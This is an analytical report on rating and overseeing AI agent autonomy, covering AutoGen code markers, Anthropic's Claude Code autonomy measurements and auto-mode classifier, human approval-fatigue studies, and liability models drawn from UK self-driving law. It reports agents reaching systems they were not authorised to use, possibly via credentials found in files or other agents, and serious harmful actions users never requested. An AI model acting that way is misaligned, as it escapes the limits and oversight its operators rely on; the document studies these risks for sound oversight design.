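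Withholding the credential is more reliable. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) proposes working out an agent's permissions for each task, and argues that nobody can misuse a credential that the system never issued, however clever the agent is. This is true of that credential, but the agent might find another one in a file or get a different agent to make the call. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their agents had reached systems they were not authorised to use.

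A company therefore has to control both what an agent can reach and which credentials it receives. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides this work among three parties. Developers build checks that run before each tool call, deployers decide which calls need fresh authorisation, and cloud providers supply closed environments with restricted access to files and networks.

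Enforcing A2 is fairly simple for the oilfield adviser, because the company can withhold every credential that would let it change a physical or production system. A3 is harder to enforce for the data-repair system, which needs to start some jobs. ExxonMobil's staff describe three controls. The system passes the requesting engineer's identity through to each tool, limits how many times an agent can repeat a step, and keeps records that nobody can alter. Passing on the identity can stop engineers from using the agent to start jobs they have no right to start. The records help only after a job has run. To make a consequential backfill wait for approval, the software that starts jobs would also have to reject any such backfill without a recorded approval.

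The company can test that rule without using the model. It can submit a harmless backfill job to a test copy of the database, using the agent's own credential and no approval. If the job runs, the software does not enforce the system's assigned level of A3.

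## Rating autonomy from source code: ten AutoGen applications

A test job shows how the software handles one request, but an assessor can also read an agent's code before anyone runs it. Cihon, Stein and colleagues did this with ten applications in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, an early pilot presented at a conference workshop in 2024 and released as a preprint in 2025. They chose this method mainly for cost and safety. An assisted evaluation of the refund agent would need a hundred test complaints and a dummy payment system to keep a mistake from sending real money, while reading the code needs neither.

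All ten applications use AutoGen, Microsoft's open-source framework for building systems in which several agents work together by exchanging messages. AutoGen provides ready-made code that developers adjust through named settings. AutoGen applications share these names, so a rater can search for them.

### Five attributes

The rater scores five attributes. Actions and environment make up the agent's impact, while orchestration, human in the loop and observability make up its oversight. A higher score means more autonomy.

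| Attribute | What the rater looks for | Lower | Middle | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | `code_execution_config` | Code execution is off | Code execution is off, but the instructions tell the model to execute functions | Nothing turns code execution off |
| Environment | `use_docker` and `browser_config` | Container, no browser | Container and browser | No container |
| Orchestration | `max_rounds` or `max_consecutive_auto_reply` | At most one round | A limit above one | No limit |
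| Human in the loop | `human_input_mode` | ALWAYS | TERMINATE, or a mixture | NEVER |
| Observability | Code for displays and logs | A display | Caching, logging or tracing | Nothing similar |

For actions, the important difference is whether the model calls registered tools, meaning tools the developer has listed, or can run any code it writes. Docker is a common program for creating containers, which are a kind of sandbox.

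Suppose the shop had built its refund agent with AutoGen. The agent has three registered tools, a container with a browser, a limit of ten automatic replies and a log, and it never asks an employee anything. It would score "higher" for human in the loop and "middle" for everything else.

Cihon and colleagues keep the five scores separate. They suggest that later versions could use more levels and account for how the attributes depend on each other. This dependence matters for the refund agent, which can't run code of its own. Its container therefore restricts little, but removing the container would still raise the agent's environment score.

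### Always, terminate and never

The clearest marker is the `human_input_mode` setting. According to the documentation of AG2, a separate version of AutoGen that two of its original creators maintain, `NEVER` means the software doesn't prompt for human input, `TERMINATE` means it prompts only when a condition for ending the conversation is met, and `ALWAYS` means it prompts every time. Under `ALWAYS`, the person can reply, end the conversation, or skip the prompt and let the agent answer automatically.

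Under ALWAYS, an employee can therefore skip every prompt and leave the agent to carry on alone, and the application still gets the lowest autonomy score. Under TERMINATE, if the person replies, the conversation continues and the count of automatic replies resets to zero. A limit of ten therefore restricts the number of automatic replies between human replies, not over the whole run.

Applications that mix settings are harder to score. In AG2's example of how to keep a person involved, the developer creates two agents. One stands in for the person and is set to ALWAYS, and the other is an AI assistant set to NEVER. Based on the markers, this combination falls in the middle class, even if a person answers the assistant at every turn. The rater has to work out which agent talks to which to see how much the person does.

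### Ten applications, three raters

Cihon and colleagues took the five most popular projects that depended on AutoGen, measured by stars (a kind of public bookmark) on the code-hosting site GitHub, and added five others that they considered significant. Three raters scored all ten.

Eight of the ten applications were in the highest class for actions, and seven were in the highest class for human in the loop because they never consulted the user. None got the lowest score for actions or observability. Cihon and colleagues suggest that people use AutoGen because they want software that does more than chat, and that open-source projects for developers tend to keep logs.

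The seven-out-of-ten result can't be used to estimate how many agents run without human input, because the sample is tiny and the researchers chose half of it themselves. The sample also includes AutoGen Studio, a platform for building agents, whose score describes a starting point that users may change.

Most of the applications kept AutoGen's default settings for oversight. One exception was Composio, whose code repeatedly overrode the default so that agents ran code outside a container. The study concludes that a framework's defaults can shape how responsibly the developers who use it behave. That seems right, and it means a framework's developers can influence the autonomy of thousands of agents built by others.

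### How far the raters agreed

The three raters reached an overall Fleiss' kappa of 0.64. Fleiss' kappa measures how much more often raters agree than they would by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers often call values between 0.61 and 0.80 substantial. By attribute, kappa ranged from 0.30 for actions to 0.67 for orchestration. The overall figure is too high to be the average of the five, because even four scores of 0.67 and one of 0.30 would average only 0.60. It presumably comes from pooling all the ratings, which changes the agreement expected by chance.

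Chance agreement also affects the low score for actions. If the raters put 80% of their ratings for actions in the highest class and 20% in the middle one, they would agree 68% of the time by chance (0.8² + 0.2²), and a kappa of 0.30 would mean they actually agreed about 78% of the time. If the ratings for orchestration were spread evenly over the three classes, chance agreement would be only 33%, and a kappa of 0.67 would also mean about 78% actual agreement. The raters may therefore have agreed about actions as often as they did about orchestration.

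A later study, *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), has a real example of this effect. People sorted agent tools, and the servers that offer them, by the kind of work they support. Agreement was higher for servers than for tools (78% versus 74%), but kappa was lower (0.32 versus 0.57).

### Why actions are hard to rate

Even allowing for chance, actions look harder to rate than orchestration, where the limit on replies is one number in one place. The middle class for actions depends on ordinary English instructions to the model, so a search for "execute the function" would miss an instruction to "use the refund tool". The highest class depends on something being absent, so a rater has to check whether any agent in the application can still run code.

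A registered tool can also do more than its name suggests. The refund agent's developer might register a tool called "prepare report" that runs the model's text as a command on the computer. The model could then run any command, even with the setting for code execution off. A rater who reads the function closely might choose the highest class, while one who trusts the setting might choose the middle one.

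The actions attribute is the closest to API access, but its classes are too broad to describe that access. An agent that can only look up orders and an agent that can also send refunds both have registered tools, so both would be in the middle class. On the trading scale, the first could be no higher than A1 and the second could be at A3. To tell them apart, a rater would have to list each tool and mark whether it reads or writes, which would take longer but probably lead to fewer disagreements.

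### What the code leaves out

Cihon and colleagues also had trouble rating the environment consistently, because an agent in a restricted environment may reach other systems through API calls. A Docker container normally has internet access. If the refund agent calls the payment provider from inside one, the container protects the shop's computer but not the shop's bank account. The payment provider may then contact a bank or a fraud-checking service, and those calls don't appear in the shop's code.

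Credentials cause a similar problem. Developers usually keep keys out of the source code for security, so a rater may see only that the program loads something called "payment key". A setting at the payment provider determines whether that key allows refunds of up to €100 or transfers of any size.

The code also can't list APIs that the agent will find during a task. A rater could conclude from the refund agent's browser and general tool for web requests that it might find an unfamiliar API. But the code wouldn't contain the courier's name, its tracking address or its misleading "delivered" status.

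A rater also cannot tell from the code how people will respond to the agent's questions, because the code is the same whether an employee answers carefully or skips every prompt. An agent set to NEVER may still need approval that the code doesn't show, if the payment provider holds every refund until an employee confirms it on the provider's website.

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), a security audit of software that runs agents on a user's own computer, also found that source code alone lacks some of the facts an auditor needs. It proposes recording the details of tool calls, permission decisions and network addresses during typical runs, and using these records to interpret the results of the code check. For the refund agent, a day of such records would reveal the courier. This loses part of the advantage of rating from source code, since somebody has to run the agent,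 but the rater would at least know beforehand what to record and which tools to replace with dummies.

### Many searches or every click

Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs approval after every mouse click. They leave the question open but suggest that the answer may depend on which kinds of action need approval.

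Suppose one version of the refund agent searches the order system, the warehouse records and the courier's website, then asks an employee to approve a €60 refund. Another version fills in the refund form on a web page and asks an employee before each of 12 clicks. The first version decides more by itself, including where to look and which evidence to trust. Under Feng and colleagues' roles, the first employee is an approver, while the second is closer to an operator.

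Both versions need a person's consent before moving money, so both are at A2 on the trading scale. The first may be better supervised, because at 1,000 requests a day the second would ask for 12,000 approvals, leaving one employee 2.4 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. Counting approvals would make the second version look far more closely supervised than it is. The first version is more autonomous in how it investigates, but neither is autonomous in paying refunds. Scoring each tool separately could show this difference, which a single human-in-the-loop score can't.

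### After AutoGen

Developers have since moved towards setting approval by tool. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes coding agents in which each tool may be always allowed, allowed case by case with a person's approval, or forbidden. Microsoft Agent Framework, the successor to AutoGen, similarly lets a developer mark a single function as always requiring approval, so the refund tool could require an employee's approval while the order lookup runs without it.

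Microsoft explains in its tutorial that when an agent reaches such a function, its run ends with a request for input. The program that called the agent must get the answer from a person and pass it back in a new run. This makes the rule easy to find in the code, but a rater must also read the calling program, which could return "approved" without asking anyone.

AutoGen no longer gets new features. Microsoft put it into maintenance mode in October 2025, according to the data company Atlan, and released Agent Framework for general use in April 2026. VentureBeat reported that Microsoft promised to continue providing bug fixes and security patches for AutoGen, and a later notice in Microsoft's *AutoGen* repository describes the project as community managed. The markers that Cihon and colleagues used still suit older AutoGen applications, and AG2 still documents `human_input_mode`. A rater would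 need a new list of markers for Agent Framework but could keep the same five attributes.

### Larger studies and automatic checks

Cihon and colleagues hoped that AI could eventually grade every open-source AutoGen application. Stein, one of the original researchers, later used a language model to classify 177,436 public agent tools from their published descriptions. The model rated whether each tool reads, reasons or acts, and whether it works in a narrow environment, such as one API, or an open one, such as the web. These two attributes are close to those in the original impact group.

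This time, human and model ratings agreed well on the type of action (81%, kappa 0.7) and less well on the environment (72%, kappa 0.3). The question about actions was simpler than in the pilot, because raters had to decide whether one described tool changes anything rather than what a whole application could do.

Stein found that tools that act rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein measured use by downloads, counting each download of a server as one use of every tool on it, whether or not an agent ever calls them. The number of servers with payment tools grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein leaves oversight to future work. The method would stop working if agents began to write their own tools as they needed them.

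Other researchers have automated checks that resemble the oversight attributes. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) presents a program that scans an agent's code for loops that could repeat costly or state-changing actions without an effective limit. This check is stricter than the pilot's test for orchestration, which puts limits of two replies and 10,000 replies in the same class. If the refund agent retried a payment whenever the provider's confirmation was late, a limit on conversation rounds might not cover the retries, and one customer could receive €60 several times.

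*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) examines features including approval and sandboxing in 157 open-source agent projects. Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) covers only 13 coding agents but in much more detail. Rombaut used an AI assistant to help navigate and summarise the code, then checked each observation against the code and recorded the file and line number. Where the code was ambiguous, Rombaut recorded the uncertainty instead of forcing a classification. Recording file and line numbers would also have helped with actions in the AutoGen pilot, because readers could have seen which line the raters disagreed about.

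All of these methods require access to the code. Rombaut left out Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because the company hadn't published its source. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the permission and safety designs of eleven systems, had to use a circulating copy of the source to include it. A company can inspect its own agents, and a certifying body could demand the code, but a customer usually can't do either. Anthropic also lacks access to the code of agents that its customers build, so it studies the individual tool calls that pass through its API instead of trying to infer how each agent works.

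## How much approval people give in practice: Claude Code

Anthropic can see much more of how people use its own coding agent, Claude Code, which edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. In February 2026 it released *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study of Claude Code sessions and of tool calls made through its public API. These records show how closely people actually supervise an agent, whereas most autonomy scales rate what a system may do or what role its user should play.

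### Two sources of data

Anthropic can link Claude Code requests into whole sessions, so it can measure how long the agent works, how often users interrupt it and whether they approve its actions one by one. But Claude Code is a single product, and people use it overwhelmingly for software work.

The API sample is broader, with 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls from thousands of customers. Anthropic sees each call with its context, such as the developer's instructions and the conversation so far, but can't link the calls into sessions. A coding job with 300 file edits therefore has 300 chances of entering the sample, while an agent that finishes in two calls has two. Anthropic also can't see what happens after the call. If the refund agent ran on Claude, Anthropic would see the request to send €60 but not the employee confirming it on the payment provider's website.

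A Claude model made the judgements the study needed, such as whether a person was involved in a call, because privacy rules prevent staff from reading the records. Anthropic checked these judgements against internal data where it could.

### Longer turns and more interruptions

A turn begins when Claude Code starts working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January, around the time the number of users doubled.

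Turn lengths rose smoothly, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that better models can't be the only cause, and that users grant less autonomy than existing models could handle. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second is harder to support with turn lengths, because one turn in a thousand reveals little about ordinary use, and a developer may be following along or away from the computer during a 45-minute turn.

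At the time, Claude Code asked for approval by default, so users had to turn on automatic approval themselves. Experienced users turned it on more often, but they also interrupted Claude Code more often.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

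According to Anthropic, new users rarely need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The approval figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start, so experience may explain only part of the difference.

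Users sometimes interrupt Claude even when nothing has gone wrong. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In another 7%, users had received enough help to continue alone.

Claude Code also stops by itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), gather test results or diagnostic information (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), ask for missing credentials or access (12%) or get approval for an action (11%). A count of approvals alone would miss most of these stops. Anthropic cautions that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions.

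### Safeguards on API calls

In the API sample, 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. This is an upper bound, because the model sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so at least 27% had no person involved, as far as Anthropic could tell. The actions appeared irreversible in 0.8% of calls.

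Human involvement dropped from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. A cautious organization would want involvement to rise with complexity, but approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

The 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample, and the share varies widely between agents. Nearly half of all calls were for software engineering, where people can usually test a change before releasing it. Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible, and a refund is also irreversible if the customer keeps the money. If the refund agent looked up one order, sent one refund and wrote one email for each complaint, two-thirds of its calls could be irreversible.

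### The new default in August 2026

Anthropic introduced another way of approving calls in March 2026. Until then, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code had by default asked the user before every file write and shell command (a text instruction to the computer). In auto mode, an AI classifier judges each call instead and allows those it classifies as safe. When it blocks a call, Claude looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

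On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Users and administrators who had set a different default kept it. Enterprise and API customers still had to opt in, which Anthropic said would give administrators time to review the change. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Agents built with Anthropic's toolkit and Claude Code sessions run by scripts still started in manual mode.

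The company's main reason was that manual approval had become a habit. Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them. The 97% alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe. Users may reject a plan simply because they want something different.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is stronger evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. They compared each tester's answer with the classifier's. The company published enough figures to work out how often both rejected the command, only the tester did, only the classifier did, or neither did.

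| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 (89%) |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 (11%) |
| Total | 143 (13.6%) | 910 (86.4%) | 1,053 |

Requiring both to agree would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone, and 110 would still have got through. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were working in a practice environment, where a mistake couldn't damage their own projects, so developers may be more careful at work.

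Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode included a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

All these figures come from the company, which has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. It reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more proposed code changes. It also says auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and it advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

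### One product at several levels

Claude Code has no single autonomy level, because its level depends on how each person runs it.

| How the user runs Claude Code | Who decides on a risky call | Trading scale | User's role (Feng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual mode | The user | A2 | Approver, or a more involved role |
| Auto mode | The classifier, and sometimes the user | A2 or A3 | Approver, for few calls |
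| Permission checks off, user watching | Claude, unless the user interrupts | A3, with few limits | Close to consultant |
| Permission checks off, user away | Claude | A3, with few limits | Observer |

Auto mode is hard to place on the trading scale because of the loophole in A2. If the classifier counts as an "equivalent external confirmation", Claude Code stays at A2 even after the person has left, although A3 describes the human involvement better.

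On 14 August, the default for subscribers who had never opened the settings changed from manual to auto mode, while Claude Code's access to their files and credentials stayed the same. "Claude Code is at A2" had been a fair description of the default until then, but the change made it doubtful. The description was already wrong for many users. In June, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, so the software wasn't enforcing the level that the default implied.

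How much autonomy an agent has depends partly on who is using it, even when the settings stay the same. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how much autonomy they gave their coding agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, and differences between activities only 2.1%. The rest may come from measurement error or from individual developers varying their approach by activity. A rating for each kind of task would therefore miss much of the variation in how people use the agent.

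The researchers first planned to ask about Feng and colleagues' five roles. Pilot participants found the roles hard and slow to interpret, so the final survey used a plain scale from close supervision to independent work. If working developers struggle to tell a consultant from an approver, a company can't expect customers to understand a rating that uses those words unless it explains them.

### How well people catch bad actions

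Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests with less attention as they pile up. Independent studies support Anthropic's claim that people approve many actions they shouldn't, but their evidence that fatigue is the reason is less clear.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, for example by reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. For a second group, a model automatically approved eight routine actions and left the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, for the person to decide. That group blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions.

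Fatigue doesn't seem to be the main problem. The second group spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with eight in the first group, but caught no more bad actions. A third group wrote their own rules beforehand, chose "ask me" for 81% of them, and then approved two-thirds of the bad actions they were asked about. Eighteen actions may be too few to tire anyone, though, so fatigue could still be a problem over a working day.

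Even so, 59.6% is far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, whereas Anthropic's testers had to interpret a command. More than a third of Yan's actions were bad, so participants had good reason to expect another, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Bad actions are also rare for the refund agent, as in Anthropic's experiment, because only 1% of its refunds are wrong.

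Unclear prompts also cause trouble outside the laboratory. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the effect of the command clear. (Some cases involved both.)

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) provides better evidence of change over time. It followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on individual lines fell by 22%. Approval of code written by human programmers fell over the same period in the same projects, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. But they might have learned that the agents' code was usually sound. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also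 found a change in approval behaviour, but not the expected decline in the language of reviewers' comments.

Developers who read an agent's code carefully don't always review its actions carefully. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully read most or all of the agent's code. The most common type was access to the internet, external APIs or connected tools (36%). Developers who knew of security incidents or bad practices involving agents were more likely to approve something without close review than those who didn't (70% versus 43%), so warning people about the risks may not be enough.

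In the earlier shop example, reviewing the 50 largest refunds costs €25 a day and addresses an expected loss of €150, so it saves money only if employees catch more than about 17% of errors. Review would prevent about €89 in losses a day at the 59.6% catch rate in Yan's experiment, but only about €20, less than its cost, at the 13.6% rate in Anthropic's. A refund is probably easier to judge than a shell command, but the shop would have to measure its own employees' catch rate, for example by including a few refunds it knows are wrong.

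### Approving each step or stepping in

Anthropic argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring approval for every action would add friction without necessarily improving safety. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Perplexity regards approval fatigue as a core weakness, and Microsoft wants only higher-impact or uncertain actions to go to a person.

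In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed, most often because the agent had misunderstood the task. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they also set limits beforehand, planned work with the agent and reviewed the result.

Someone who follows a whole run can notice problems that are hard to see when approving one action at a time. When the small courier's API reports parcels as "delivered" too early, an employee approving one €60 refund has no reason to object. A colleague watching the day's totals might notice 20 refunds for parcels sent with that courier and no coats in the warehouse.

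But a person has to notice a problem before stepping in, and one study suggests people often don't. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a fault without any warning sign. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such faults. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't fix the fault, they rated their confidence in the finished work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

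Anthropic suggests that experienced users may interrupt more because they have better instincts for when to do so. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between experience with AI agents and fixing the hidden faults, although better Python programmers fixed more of them. A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a fault-free task came in between. These numbers are small, but it seems unwise to rely on someone noticing a mistake after a long run of good work.

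The person also needs enough time to act. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that people watching an agent operate a website often missed actions because the screen changed too quickly. An agent can issue a refund just as fast, and stopping it afterwards protects only later customers. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise by intervention because people can test the code before releasing it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that review afterwards isn't enough for irreversible actions with unacceptable risks, and calls for measures such as requiring a person to confirm the action first.

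The case for stepping in is therefore strongest when an agent's work is reversible and its mistakes are visible, as in much of programming. For the refund agent, a mixture of approving and stepping in looks better. An employee could approve only the 50 largest refunds. That would leave over nine minutes for each in an eight-hour day, instead of 29 seconds, and the employee could use most of that time to watch totals and halt the agent if they look wrong. The emails are irreversible too, but approving 1,000 of them a day would again leave only about 29 seconds for each. The shop could instead have the host send only fixed templates with no field for a home address.

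## Autonomy levels and liability: the UK Automated Vehicles Act as a model

Employees who check refunds in a hurry will miss some errors, and somebody has to bear the loss. Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2025), in *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, propose using an agent's autonomy level to help decide who. They developed the idea from a 2024 workshop paper into a policy brief for the think tank Interface, in cooperation with the Ada Lovelace Institute. Their model is the UK Automated Vehicles Act, under which a company is responsible for the driving, instead of the person in the driver's seat, once the government accepts that a car can drive itself.

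The brief deals mainly with tort law, which lets people claim compensation for harm even if they have no contract with whoever caused it. In a negligence claim, the injured party must usually show that the other side failed to take reasonable care to prevent a foreseeable harm. Under strict liability, which usually covers abnormally dangerous activities, the injured party doesn't have to show carelessness. Soder and colleagues think autonomy levels could help courts judge what care to expect from each party, and help lawmakers decide when strict liability is justified.

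### Who answers at each level

The level depends on how broad the agent's tasks are, whether the user or the agent decides when and how to act, and which outside tools and environments the agent can reach.

| Level | What the agent does | Who mainly answers for harm | Is strict liability appropriate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Performs a few narrow tasks under close oversight | User | Unlikely |
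| 3 | Falls between the narrow and the open-ended agents | User, or starting to shift to developers | Unlikely |
| 4 | Pursues broad goals, possibly with checks such as sign-off for payments | Shifting to developers | Depends on how far the checks reduce the risk |
| 5 | Pursues broad goals with very open access and little human intervention | Developers more than users | Possibly |

The scale is not an accepted standard, and the brief is inconsistent about level 3. In its summary, responsibility starts to shift to developers at that level, but in its main text, users remain in charge through level 3 and liability shifts away from them only at levels 4 and 5.

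The three criteria can also point to different levels. At A3 on the trading scale, the refund agent has one narrow task and a few tools, which suggests level 1 or 2. But it sends refunds without asking anyone, which suggests level 5. Since Soder and colleagues want liability to follow control, who decides should probably outweigh the other two criteria.

The brief sorts everyone involved into developers and users. Developers include the maker of the base model and the supplier of the software around it. The brief would often hold them jointly responsible, so that an injured person doesn't have to work out which one made the mistake. The shop has no category of its own, even though it deploys the system and sets the refund limits.

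### What changes when a car drives itself

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* has one main threshold, the "self-driving test", although Soder and colleagues describe British law as relying on levels of autonomy. A feature of a car passes the test if it can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring or controlling it, and the Secretary of State decides whether it passes. If it fails, the driver remains responsible at all times, however much the software does. An "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, answers for how the car drives if the feature passes and the car is authorised. The entity will be listed in a public register.

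Some authorised cars will still need a person who can take the controls, for example because they drive themselves only on motorways. While the car is driving itself, this person is the "user-in-charge", who doesn't have to watch the road and generally commits no offence if the car runs a red light. Other cars will need no such person, but a licensed operator must oversee them. The operator has to know where its cars are, maintain them and insure them.

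The user-in-charge must still be fit to drive, stay awake in the driving seat and stay off their phone. They are also responsible for insurance, secure loads and children's seat belts. Under sections 46 to 49 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, they can commit an offence if a toll goes unpaid or they leave the car badly parked. If the car issues a "transition demand", a request to take over, their immunity generally ends when the transition period ends. They also have no immunity if they tamper with the car to make it drive itself where it isn't authorised to do so.

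This immunity only covers prosecution for driving offences. Compensation for injuries comes under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The insurer pays the injured person promptly and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The 2018 Act is the closer model for a refund agent, because a dispute over €60 is about money.

### A wrong refund, party by party

Suppose the small courier's API reports a returned coat as "delivered" too early, the agent refunds €60, and the coat never reaches the warehouse. If an employee approved the refund, that employee resembles a driver using driver assistance. If nobody did, the shop resembles the licensed operator and the agent's developer resembles the authorised self-driving entity.

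The courier resembles a traffic authority. Under the 2024 Act, the government can require traffic authorities to publish speed limits and road closures in a common digital format for self-driving cars to use. The courier has no similar duty to use "delivered" in the same sense as other couriers.

The table applies the analogy to the four parties. It shows where responsibility would probably lie under this approach, not how a court would rule today.

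| Party | Supervised: an employee approves the refund | Fully autonomous: nobody approves it |
|---|---|---|
| User (employee) | Answers for a careless approval, if there was time and information to judge | Answers for little beyond giving the agent an unsuitable task |
| Deployer (shop) | Answers for staffing, training and refund limits | Answers for choosing the agent, setting its limits and halting it when totals look wrong |
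| Developer | Answers if the software hid the source of the evidence or skipped the approval | Answers for how the agent weighs evidence and decides |
| API provider (courier) | Answers for a misleading status, if it owed the shop accurate data | The same, but no employee might catch the error |

The developer's row changes most. The employee's row matters less than it would in a car, because employers are normally liable to outsiders for mistakes their staff make at work. A car crash often injures a stranger, but here the shop has lost its own money and has to find someone else to claim it from.

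Deciding who is liable for an AI system's error may be hard, because each party has an excuse. *Agentic Accountability* gives the example of a wrong refund. The user didn't perform the action, the developer didn't anticipate the exact situation, and the deployer configured the system but didn't tell it to make this error.

*Acting with AI* (2026) argues that tort law can already divide liability, so there is no need to choose between blaming the user and holding the developer strictly liable. Under comparative fault, each party bears a share according to its part in the harm. Suppose the false "delivered" reports cost the shop €1,200, and a court assigns 50% of the fault to the shop for not vetting the API, 30% to the developer and 20% to the courier. The shop could then recover €600, with €360 as the developer's share and €240 as the courier's. Under joint and several liability, it could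 collect the whole €600 from the developer if the courier had gone bankrupt. These percentages are invented. Finding the right ones is the hard part, but an autonomy level could be one piece of evidence.

When an agent makes an unwanted purchase, the user is the victim. Suppose a consumer asks a shopping agent for one coat and it orders ten. At a supervised level, the consumer confirmed the order for ten and resembles a driver who wasn't watching the road. The case against the developer is stronger at a fully autonomous level, because the consumer never saw the order. Consumers in the EU can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days, so the loss may be no more than the return postage.

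### Approval before use

A user-in-charge can reasonably stop watching the road because the government has checked and authorised the car first. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, each authorisation must specify whether the feature needs a user-in-charge, how people switch it on and off, and the locations and circumstances it covers. The Act also makes it a crime for companies to mislead the regulator about safety, and lets the government suspend an authorisation.

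Nobody authorises agents in this way. An equivalent authorisation for the refund agent might cover refunds of up to €100 through one version of the payment provider's API. The agent would be operating outside those conditions the first time it called the courier's API, and the payment provider could make them invalid overnight by changing the unit for amounts in its API from cents to euros.

Soder and colleagues recognise this gap. They conclude that users must take more care in choosing an agent, and developers must provide clear information about what it can do safely. They also warn against moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when someone else pays. If a level 5 label freed users from liability, a shop could deploy a reckless agent and leave its developer to pay for the damage. They therefore argue that neither side should be entirely free of liability. This is sensible,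 but it gives up much of the clarity that makes the driving law attractive.

The 2024 Act's rule on withdrawn authorisations would be easier to borrow. A user-in-charge who could not reasonably have known that an authorisation had ended keeps their immunity. A similar rule could protect a shop if its AI developer withdrew a safety claim without telling it, but only if the claim had been specific.

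### Could a developer choose the label?

If liability depended on an agent's autonomy level, developers would have a reason to influence that level. Soder and colleagues see this as an advantage, since a developer might require approval for payments to bring an agent down from level 5 to level 3 or 4. But a developer could also add an approval button that nobody has time to use. Feng and colleagues treat the level as the developer's design decision, so basing liability on a scale like theirs would let the developer help decide who is liable.

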